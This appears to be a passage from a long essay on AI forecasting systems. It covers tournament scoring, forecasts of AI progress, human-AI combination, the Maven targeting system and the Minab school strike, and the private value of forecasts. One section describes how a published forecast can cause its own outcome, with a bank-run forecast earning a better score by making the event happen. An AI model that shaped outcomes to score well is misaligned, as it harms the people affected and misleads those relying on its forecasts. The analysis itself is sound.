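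Now suppose an adviser suggests telling the rival about the change in advance and offering talks, which lowers the chance of a buildup to 10%. The risk then falls to about 10%. A system that accurately compared the navy's two original options would not have found this third option, because nobody asked about it. Tournament questions specify the event in advance, so a good score doesn't show that a system can generate useful options.

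A plan with three options at each of five stages has 243 possible paths before counting the rival's responses, and most of the choices should depend on what the navy learns along the way. Such a plan fits poorly with FutureSearch's conditions, which require a single decision that comes soon and is hard to reverse.

Researchers could use the Freeciv method to test some of this. A system could propose several moves from a saved position, and researchers could play out each one 1,000 times to see whether the move it ranked first worked best and whether it had missed a better one. However, the rivals in Lee and colleagues' games follow fixed rules. A system could learn to exploit those rules without getting better at anticipating people, who change their behaviour once they notice what an opponent is doing.

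In a war game, people or AI models play the rival governments, so the opponents can adapt. This can reveal a response that the planners hadn't considered, but it can show how likely that response is only if the players behave like the governments they represent. If one AI model plays every side, the sides may understand each other far better than real enemies would, and the game would understate the risk of a war that starts by mistake.

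## Forecasting the progress of AI

Many of the decisions that supporters hope AI forecasters will improve depend on how fast AI itself advances. A government that expects AI systems to do most scientific research by 2029 has reason to negotiate safety rules now, while one that expects this in 2050 can wait and learn more. If AI forecasters are accurate about elections and inflation but wrong about AI, they will be least useful for the decisions that made people want them early.

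Alexander points out that people who work on AI safety already take forecasts seriously, so they could use accurate forecasts of AI in policy work and grantmaking straight away. Governments tend to wait for scientific agreement, which can take decades. Cotra (2026) notes in *Science and speculation* that Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, probably about 80 years before scientists broadly agreed. A proven record of forecasting AI would give governments a reason to act on forecasts sooner. But Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", because methods that work well on other subjects seem to fail on AI.

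### Why AI progress is hard to forecast

Forecasters usually begin with how often similar events have happened, but few past technologies resemble AI. They can extend AI's own trends instead, but those trends have sped up. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one.

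Todd also misread how test scores rise. Suppose an AI model's score on a hard test doubles from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects another two points every six months will predict 10% two years after the start, but if the score keeps doubling, it will be 32%.

Forecasts of AI progress can be too low even when they allow for a faster trend. The evaluation group METR measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. In January 2026 the best model's time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had guessed 24 hours to allow for faster progress. By early March a new model was already measured at about 12 hours, and although this estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3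 to 66 hours), Cotra thought the guess was much too low.

Questions about the distant future also give forecasters little practice. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere argues that people who do well on short-term questions may learn to expect little change, which could hurt them on longer-term ones. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that none will happen in ten years. In that case, a forecaster who said 0% every year will score better than one who correctly said 2%.

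AI forecasters may have the same tendency, because Metaculus's template prompt favours the status quo and most questions in at least one training set resolved no. Both are sensible for questions about next month's news, but they could make a system too cautious when forecasting AI progress.

Some of the most important terms are also vague. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI", meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Other questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, resolve too late to be useful. A high forecast of such a risk might lead people to prevent it, and the forecast would then look wrong.

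### The record since 2022

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, including superforecasters and subject experts, forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They had incentives both to be accurate and to persuade each other. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

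However, both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. A general habit of predicting too little change therefore can't explain both errors.

The two groups were equally accurate over all 38 questions, but they may not be equally good at forecasting AI. Todd reviewed the 18 months to October 2026 and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The table gives some of Todd's examples, several from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey that the institute began in 2025.

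| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
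| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more.

Superforecasters have also expected AI to be slow to overtake them. In a February 2026 LEAP survey described by Good Judgment, their median forecast was that AI would beat their ForecastBench score by 2028. They were the most optimistic group in the survey, but the institute announced likely parity five months later.

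Some predictions have instead overestimated progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and four of the five it had settled by September 2026 were too optimistic. One was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five bold claims are a poor sample of forecasts in general, but they show that predicting faster progress doesn't always make a forecast more accurate.

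A more careful test comes from grading *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace on quantitative measures, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. Kokotajlo helped write the scenario, but he and Lifland still found that it had predicted faster progress than occurred. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts because most others were further off.

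Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Progress on tests can also exaggerate what AI does at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses METR's measure to estimate how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time, and compares the estimates with figures from inside two AI companies. The estimated length was 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. A forecaster who underestimates the next test score may therefore still give a government good advice about jobs.

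### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Alexander writes that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve another that year.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours at an estimated cost of at least $10 million, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November.

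Alexander gives no source for the 5%, so we can't check its exact wording. Other forecasts show how much the wording matters:

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves an open problem of this kind | Median date about 2054 |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem, or substantially helps to, by 2030 | 20.4% |
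| LEAP superforecasters | August–September 2025 | The same | 20.5% |
| Metaculus users | June 2026 | AI solves one independently, with publication in a peer-reviewed journal, before 2030 | 26.5% |

The first row comes from a survey that Todd cites. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the experts' median rose to 60% for 2040. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027.

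The median date in Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had moved only slightly later since August 2025, from August 2035 to December 2035. Only 17 people had made forecasts, and some may not have returned to update them.

A LEAP forecast can also score well for reasons that have little to do with AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave AI only a 2% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 because of the prize rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute must accept the solution, and it waits at least two years after publication. A solution from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so Mayland's 2% should earn an almost perfect Brier score although AI solved the problem in 2026. He gave 40%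 for 2030, about twice the panel's median.

Mayland's main reason for the higher figure was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was being serious or promoting the company. The rate of past solutions was little help. One solution in 25 years suggests about 4% a year, close to the 5% that Alexander reports, but that is the rate for human mathematicians, not thousands of AI agents.

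### How many misses would show a broken method

Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem with how forecasters handle AI. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see about one in twenty of the events given 5% happen. Among 20 independent events of this kind, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

and people will naturally talk about the one that did.

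A single outcome can still help us choose between forecasters. If a rival had given the Millennium solution a 40% chance, the outcome would have been eight times as likely under the rival's forecast as under the 5% one. That is evidence for the rival, though with enough people making bold predictions, some will be right by luck.

Suppose forecasters give a 5% chance to each of 28 independent advances in AI. Four or more of the advances will happen only about 5% of the time if the forecasters are calibrated, but about 84% of the time if the real chance of each is 20%. Around 30 independent questions would usually be enough to detect an error this large. If the real chance were 10%, it would take well over 100 questions.

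Todd's examples are far from independent, because faster progress in AI models pushed up the test scores, the task lengths and probably the revenue together. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.3, then 28 questions are worth about

28 / (1 + 27 × 0.3) ≈ 3

independent ones, and a thousand questions would be worth only slightly more. This supports the experts who see a run of related misses rather than a broken method.

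Forecasts from separate periods would test for bias better than extra questions about the same surge. Alexander says top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. If errors in either direction were equally likely and each year were independent, four underestimates in a row would happen by chance one time in 16. The 2022 tournament and the 2025 forecasts also missed in the same direction. These errors make a real bias more likely than not, but they don't show how large it is or whether it will continue. Todd says forecasters had corrected the two mistakes about trends by the end of 2025, which made later forecasts more accurate.

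Platt scaling, the usual correction for overcautious AI forecasters, could worsen underestimates of AI progress. The AIA Forecaster's version would turn a 5% forecast of an AI breakthrough into 0.6%. Developers could fit a separate correction for questions about AI, but they would have only a few years of closely related outcomes to fit it on.

### The treaty forecast that Alexander set aside

For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two AI systems about the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander's movement had recently put much of its money and energy into securing such a treaty.

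Alexander disregarded the answers, reasoning that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters handle well. AI experts had also predicted AI progress better than superforecasters in the past. Alexander admitted that disregarding the answers was "a bad look" in a post about other people failing to trust these systems.

The record on AI progress gives only limited support for this decision, because the forecasting errors were mostly about AI capabilities, while a treaty depends on what two governments will agree to. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records on AI capabilities have done much worse on politics. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents, but its political and geopolitical forecasts were mostly wrong. An expert's success in forecasting AI capabilities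 is therefore a weak reason to trust their forecasts about a treaty.

Faster AI progress could still make a treaty more likely by alarming both governments. Suppose the systems assumed a 10% chance of an alarming advance, with a 10% chance of a treaty if it happened and 0.5% if it didn't. Their forecast would be

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.5% ≈ 1.5%

If the chance of an alarming advance is really 50%, the forecast for the treaty rises to about 5%, which is still unlikely. Someone who thinks the systems underestimate AI can adjust the systems' forecasts this way instead of discarding them.

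Alexander could also have accepted the forecasts and still supported the campaign. A campaign that raised the chance of a treaty from 1% to 2% might be very valuable to someone who thinks the treaty would prevent a catastrophe. How much campaigning would raise that chance is a causal question, and Alexander had asked only how likely the treaty was.

A user can reasonably set a forecast aside if they have a specific reason to distrust the system on that subject and would have applied the same reason to a forecast they liked. The treaty question would have been just as unusual if the forecasts had been 40% instead of 1%, so a campaigner who would have quoted 40% to donors has no good reason to ignore 1%. Someone who distrusts both systems still needs an estimate from another source, and the treaty's novelty is no reason to think it likely.

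## How people and institutions use machine forecasts

An accurate forecast is useful only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, so it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 10%. If people know only that the average risk is 8%, nobody takes the precaution, and the expected loss is 8 per case.

Now suppose a forecaster can separate the fifth of cases with a 32% risk from the rest, which have a 2% risk. People take the precaution only in the risky fifth, at an average cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2 per case. Losses in the other cases add 0.8 × 2% × 100 = 1.6. The total is 3.6, so the forecasts save 4.4 per case.

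The same forecasts are worth less to people whose precautions cost more or less than this:

| Cost of the precaution | Expected cost without forecasts | Expected cost with forecasts | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 25 | 8 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Someone whose precaution costs 1 always takes it, and someone whose precaution costs 40 never does. A better forecaster might forecast 38% for some cases and 0.5% for the rest, which would improve the Brier score from 0.059 to 0.051. The person whose precaution costs 40 would still save nothing, because no forecast exceeds 40%.

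Calibration also affects decisions. If the forecaster reported 8% and 0.5% for the cases at 32% and 2%, nobody with a 10% threshold would act, although the forecasts would still separate the risky cases from the safe ones. Someone choosing between two systems should therefore compare how their own decisions would have turned out with each one, as well as the Brier scores. Xu and colleagues note that predicting well and making profitable decisions also differed in M6, a forecasting competition about financial assets.

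### People working with an AI forecaster

An early experiment suggests that people forecast better with an AI assistant, though the reason is unclear. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024) asked members of the public to forecast six numbers for the end of the year, including how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December and the total computing speed of the Bitcoin network.

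The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three chatbots. A "careful" assistant ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. A "biased" assistant ran on the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used a much weaker model with instructions not to forecast. The table gives average errors for the 991 people who passed an attention check and used their chatbot.

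| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Careful | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Biased | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The careful assistant reduced errors by 24% and the biased one by 28%, but the difference was not significant. This is surprising because the biased assistant's own forecasts were worse on every question. For example, it overestimated migrant arrivals by 471%, compared with 20% for the careful assistant.

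Many participants may have had no idea how large the numbers should be. Before the researchers trimmed the extreme answers, a few of them made the groups' average errors differ by up to a factor of a thousand on some questions. Almost any plausible figure would help someone with so little sense of the scale, but it would help an official forecasting in a familiar field much less. With the Bitcoin question excluded, people did significantly better with the careful assistant than with the biased one.

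Schoenegger and colleagues gave the control group a chatbot as well, so that every group would spend some time engaging with the questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much an assistant helps compared with having no AI. The researchers expected the assistants to help weaker forecasters most and to make the crowd's answers too similar, but found no consistent evidence of either.

Current forecasting systems are far better than GPT-4 Turbo, so it now matters more whether a person improves the machine's forecast or spoils it. Suppose both make errors that average zero. The machine's typical error is m, the person's is h, and their errors have correlation ρ. Giving the person's forecast some weight helps only if

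ρ < m/h

A person whose errors are twice as large as the machine's can still improve the forecast if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. But if the correlation is 0.2, the best weight for the person's forecast is only about 14%, which reduces the average squared error by 9% compared with using the machine's forecast alone. Weighting the two forecasts equally would increase it by 45%.

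People who see the machine's forecast first will probably repeat some of its errors, so they should write down their own forecast before looking. People are most likely to improve on the machine's forecast when they know something it can't find, such as what a minister said in private. Access to a good system doesn't guarantee better decisions. Schoenegger and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which AI assistance did not improve diagnoses.

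The Pros' strong individual results in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament suggest that some people can still add to what AI tools provide. But an ordinary official who overrides a good system may well make the forecast worse.

### Forecasting programmes in government

The RAND Forecasting Initiative combined probabilities from thousands of people on questions about geopolitics, technology and policy. Getting decision-makers to use these human forecasts was a problem, as it is with machine forecasts. The programme began at Georgetown University and moved to the University of Maryland before RAND, a US research organisation, took it over. RAND (2025) said in *The RAND Forecasting Initiative Delivers Decisionmakers Unique Insights* that it aimed to make the programme the world's leading crowd forecaster on policy questions.

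The programme has since closed, and the archive that RAND left online does not give a reason. A shortage of forecasts was clearly not the problem, because the archive lists 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people on 409 questions, or about 490 per question.

*RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* gives examples of how researchers used the forecasts. One team studied how US chip export controls were affecting China's strategy, and compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts. A team member expected the results to "help inform proposed policy actions". These examples are evidence that researchers used the forecasts, but not that a government changed a decision because of them.

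Interest in the methods continued after the programme ended. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (May 2026), RAND tried to fit forecasting to the structured techniques that intelligence analysts already use to check their reasoning.

Companies are also trying AI forecasts, as in Preseen's pilots with hedge funds. A hedge fund can compare its profits with and without the forecasts, while a ministry can rarely measure so clearly whether its decisions improved.

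### The Maven system and the strike on Minab

Military targeting is a harder case, because officers may have only minutes to judge a machine's advice and a mistake can kill people. The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests how to attack. These outputs are uncertain judgements rather than probabilities of future events, but people still have to decide whether to trust them.

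The US military used Maven in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. One strike on the first day hit an elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

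The school was on a site that US records still listed as military. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report, says an analyst noticed changes there in 2019. Nobody saw the analyst's note, because the military's computer systems weren't connected.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who said in March that people were responsible for the strike. The military probably took the site from a list that analysts had compiled over decades, and it used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make the mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school.

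Later reports focused more on how people used the software. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cited three sources who told CNN that the targeting platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, but that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". In September, Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed over-reliance on AI among several preventable failures. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) adds old satellite images to the causes and includes Palantir's reply that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

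These accounts may all be partly right. People seem to have put the school on the target list, which is consistent with Palantir's reply, and over-reliance on the software could explain why nobody took it off. If CNN's sources are correct, the software also gave a useful warning, which officials trusted too little even though they relied too much on another of its outputs. Much of this evidence comes from unnamed sources, some of whom may want to shift the blame.

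The role of AI models is also unclear. The Decoder says that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents.

The pace of the war made careful checking difficult. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If checking each target properly took half an hour, checking them all would take 500 hours, or 21 people working a full day without a break. Even if 99.5% of the targets were correct, 13,000 strikes would include 65 mistakes.

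The military also had fewer people looking for such mistakes. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) sees the strike as part of an older pattern that includes US strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021.

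We can't judge from one tragedy whether Maven makes such mistakes more or less common. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked at early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. According to 2024 Pentagon figures repeated by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are probably out of date, and the mistake at Minab reportedly came from old records rather than a failure to recognise an object.

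Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Forecasting tournaments check answers by scoring every forecast. An army could similarly record each recommendation, who accepted it and what the strike hit.

A system can also perform its task well without helping with the larger decision. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that targeting systems help commanders strike more targets but don't address whether more strikes will bring victory. By July the US commander had reportedly said the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November.

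Governments have kept buying Maven. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the Pentagon gave the system long-term status in March. *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) reports that Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million on 27 November. These purchases show that governments want the software, but they are weak evidence that it improves their decisions.

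### Why people ignore accurate advice

Following good advice can make someone look wrong most of the time. In the example with the 32% forecasts, the precaution turns out to be unnecessary 68% of the time people take it. An official whose superiors judge each case separately may stop acting on the forecasts, even though acting on them saves money overall.

This problem is worse for alerts about rare mistakes. Suppose software flags 400 of 1,000 targets because the intelligence is old, and two of the 400 are civilian buildings. Someone who ignores every alert will be right 398 times. Checking all 400 at half an hour each would take 200 hours, so skipping any one check may seem reasonable, although the two mistakes could kill hundreds of people. Alerts would be harder to dismiss if they were based on how many people might be at risk, and not only on the age of the intelligence.

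Organisations can also have reasons to avoid probabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, which proposes reviving crowd forecasting in the US intelligence agencies, says that earlier attempts to introduce probability estimates failed largely because of internal politics. Writing that an attack has a 70% chance of happening, instead of that it "may" happen, makes it easier to score the accuracy of the analyst and of the manager who approved the report.

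The proposal recommends training senior leaders to interpret forecasts, giving policymakers a simple way to request them, and reviewing how the forecasts affected decisions. The review could be the most useful part, because it would provide the evidence critics of forecasting say is missing. The proposal also presents crowd forecasts as a complement to ordinary analysis, which would give analysts less reason to resist them.

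### When many institutions use the same model

Institutions that rely on the same AI model may all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 20 banks each use a model that has a 5% chance of missing the signs of a crisis. On average, one bank misses them, whether or not the banks use the same model. If their models err independently, the chance that five or more banks miss the signs is about 0.3%. If the banks all use the same model, there is a 5% chance that all 20 miss the signs.

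The economy might cope with one or two unprepared banks but not with 20. Each bank still has good reason to choose the most accurate model, even if every other bank has chosen it. If a bank used a weaker model for variety, its own forecasts would be worse, and most of the benefit would go to others.

Buying forecasts from several companies helps less than it appears to, because many forecasting systems use models from the same few developers. They may also use the same news and start from the same market prices. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent loss of variety when people used a shared assistant, but those people could ask it different questions and reject its answers. An institution that puts one system's number directly into its procedures has fewer chances to correct a shared error.

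Replacing the model doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. In October 2026, Palantir's chief technology officer said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If everyone switches together, they exchange one set of shared errors for another. Running two models on the same question can reveal some errors, but not those that come from shared data. At Minab, for example, both models could have read the same outdated record.

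### Forecasts that change the outcome

Xu and colleagues list the effect of forecasts on the events they predict as an open problem. Suppose an outbreak has a 40% chance of happening if a government does nothing and a 5% chance if it starts vaccinating. The government vaccinates if the published forecast is above 30% and does nothing otherwise. Any forecast above 30% then lowers the true chance to 5%, and any other forecast leaves it at 40%, so no published number can be accurate.

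The forecaster can avoid this by publishing both causal forecasts, 40% without vaccination and 5% with it. These remain correct whatever the government decides, and they are more useful to it than a single number.

In other cases, more than one forecast can be accurate. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its customers stay calm. If a trusted system publishes a forecast above 50%, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. A forecast of 5% would be accurate, and so would one of 99%. Their expected Brier scores are

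0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099

so the forecast that ruins the bank gets the better score. The Brier score rewards an honest forecast when the forecast can't affect the event. When it can, the score also rewards making the event more predictable.

If many people act on a system's published forecasts, they can change the outcomes. Training the system on those outcomes could then reinforce forecasts like the 99% one, even if nobody intended it. Training on past events avoids this because a new forecast can't change an old outcome. Training on live events is also safe as long as nobody acts on the forecasts, so developers should keep the forecasts they train on private.

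## Who gains from better forecasts

Suppose a forecasting system gives a 30% chance that a new strain of flu will spread around the world within four months. A health ministry could order tests and start work on a vaccine. If this made the outbreak smaller, other countries would benefit too. An investment fund could sell its airline shares before the price falls, but the buyers would lose as much as the fund saved.

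Forecasts about conflict can help one government gain at another's expense, or help both avoid a war. A government that expects its rival to back down can demand more from it, but if both governments expect a ruinous war, they have a reason to settle.

Some people already seem to profit from advance knowledge of conflict. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers every settled market on Polymarket and reports signs of insider trading in bets on military and political events. Longshot bets in military markets won 52% of the time, though longshots should usually lose. This doesn't prove that any particular bettor had secret information. Someone who knew of a planned strike could make money from it, while civilians near the target could use the same knowledge to escape. If the bet moved the price, it might warn those civilians, but it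 would also warn the enemy's army.

### Private and shared forecasts

A forecast can make its owner richer without making society richer. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagines a community of identical people who will each have 200 units of corn next year if the harvest is good and 80 if it is bad. They can trade claims to corn that pay out only in a good year or only in a bad one. Each person can also give up one unit now to get 2.5 extra units next year, but must choose in advance whether the extra corn will come in a good year or a bad one. Corn is worth more when it is scarce, so without a forecast everyone invests for a bad year.

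The table shows how much corn a person has next year if someone can forecast the harvest perfectly.

| Who has the forecast | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 82.5 |
| Everybody | 202.5 | 82.5 |
| One person (that person's corn) | 337.5 | 202.5 |

Sharing the forecast adds 2.5 units per person in a good year, because everyone then makes the right investment. A person who keeps it private gains 137.5 units in a good year and 120 in a bad one by selling claims that will turn out to be worthless and buying claims that will pay off. This whole gain comes from other people, because that person doesn't make the useful investment. Before a good year, it is more profitable to invest for a bad year like everyone else and sell the resulting claims to people without the forecast.

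The public gains little here because the forecast can improve only one small investment. A shared warning that prevented a famine would be worth far more to the community, but each person would still have a reason to want the warning before others got it.

Hirshleifer points out that after buying the right claims, a speculator wants to publish the forecast because the news raises the claims' price. Speculators may therefore delay publishing a forecast rather than hide it for good. Even a short delay can matter, since an outbreak that doubles every three days grows about fivefold in a week.

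Evidence from the stock market supports the idea that sharing a forecast reduces its trading value. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 variables that researchers had used to predict returns. Portfolios based on these variables earned 26% less on data outside the original studies, which could mean that some of the patterns had been flukes, and 58% less after the research was published. McLean and Pontiff attribute the difference of 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published research. AI forecasts differ from these variables but would lose value in the same way if many traders acted on them.

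### Turning forecasts into profits

According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a startup founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Agarwal, who invested in the company, Preseen, puts the figure at roughly $1.9 million and says its co-founder Theo Summer made the money before the company existed. Agarwal doesn't say that an AI did the trading.

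Growth on that scale means doubling the money about every two weeks. A few people could do this by luck. If a million people each started with $35 and bet everything on 16 fair coin tosses in a row, about 15 of them would end up with $2.3 million, and we would hear about those 15. Luck is a much less likely explanation if the money came from many small bets, but neither account includes the trades. Preseen's tournament results are better evidence of skill. They include first place in Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest on financial questions that humans also entered.

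At the same rate of growth, the account would have passed $100 billion after another seven months. Alexander asked whether the founder could do it again. The founder said no, because his AI had already made the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

A small advantage can produce large profits if a trader can use it often. Suppose a market price implies a 66% chance and the true chance is 70%. The Kelly criterion, a formula for the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run, recommends betting

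(0.70 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 12%

of the trader's money. The money then grows by about 0.36% per bet in the long run, so 1,000 bets in a row would typically multiply it by 38, ignoring fees. But if other traders have the same forecast, they will push the price towards 70% and the advantage will disappear.

General-purpose models have done badly as traders. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and they lost between 16% and 31%. The models that did more research didn't do better. The same models lost an average of only about 1% on Polymarket, where they could choose from all the markets but traded for a shorter time. Newer models may do better.

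A trader also needs rules for which forecasts to bet on and how much to stake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, applied several sets of rules to the same saved forecasts:

| Trading rule | Trades | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Same stake on every forecast | 58 | −10.7% |
| Bigger stakes where the forecast differed more from the price | 58 | −55.5% |
| Weaker forecasts removed, same stake on the rest | 42 | −4.7% |
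| Weaker forecasts removed, a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | +15.9% |

The last two rows cover the same 42 trades, so the profit depended entirely on which trades got the larger stakes. With so few trades, one or two lucky bets could explain the profit. The large loss in the second row is a warning that models are often wrong when they disagree strongly with the market.

A few automated traders already take most of the profits on Polymarket. In *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, Silverman, Popper and Patino analysed every account active from the start of 2025 until about April 2026. Accounts that traded often enough to look like bots made $131 million, 823 of them made most of it, and everyone else lost the same amount. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* that the top 1% of profitable users took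 76.5% of the profits.

These profits don't show that the winners were better forecasters. Joshua Della Vedova, the business professor whose definition of a bot the Bloomberg analysis used, found that ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than bots did. The bots made money by trading earlier and at better prices. *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reports that Kalshi also gives trading firms exclusive perks for quoting prices to its other users. So a member of the public who bought an equally good forecast would probably still lose to these firms.

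### Computing power and unreleased models

Organisations with more computing power can forecast more questions and research each one more deeply. Alexander paid $8 for one forecast, and at that price $1 million would buy 125,000.

Deeper research improves a forecast, but with diminishing returns. The AIA Forecaster, for example, got most of the benefit of averaging from its first five forecasts. With a large budget, it is therefore probably easier to forecast more questions than to forecast each one more accurately. Forecasting more questions is most useful to someone searching for other people's mistakes, such as a fund that checks 100,000 prices to find the few that are wrong. The fund benefits from each extra forecast, while a family deciding whether to move house needs only a handful.

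The leading AI companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. At the pace of past improvement in Metaculus's tournaments, a model six months ahead would score about 5 points more per question. A good scaffold adds roughly as much, so outsiders with a scaffold might keep up with a company that used its unreleased model without one. But the company could build a scaffold too, and outsiders can't measure its lead unless it enters the model in a public test.

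Forethought worries that an early lead in forecasting tools could grow, a risk it calls "epistemic power concentration". Whoever has the best tools could use them to gain money or political influence, then use those gains to stay ahead. For example, a government in a trade dispute could test thousands of possible responses before acting, while its rival relied on the judgment of a few officials.

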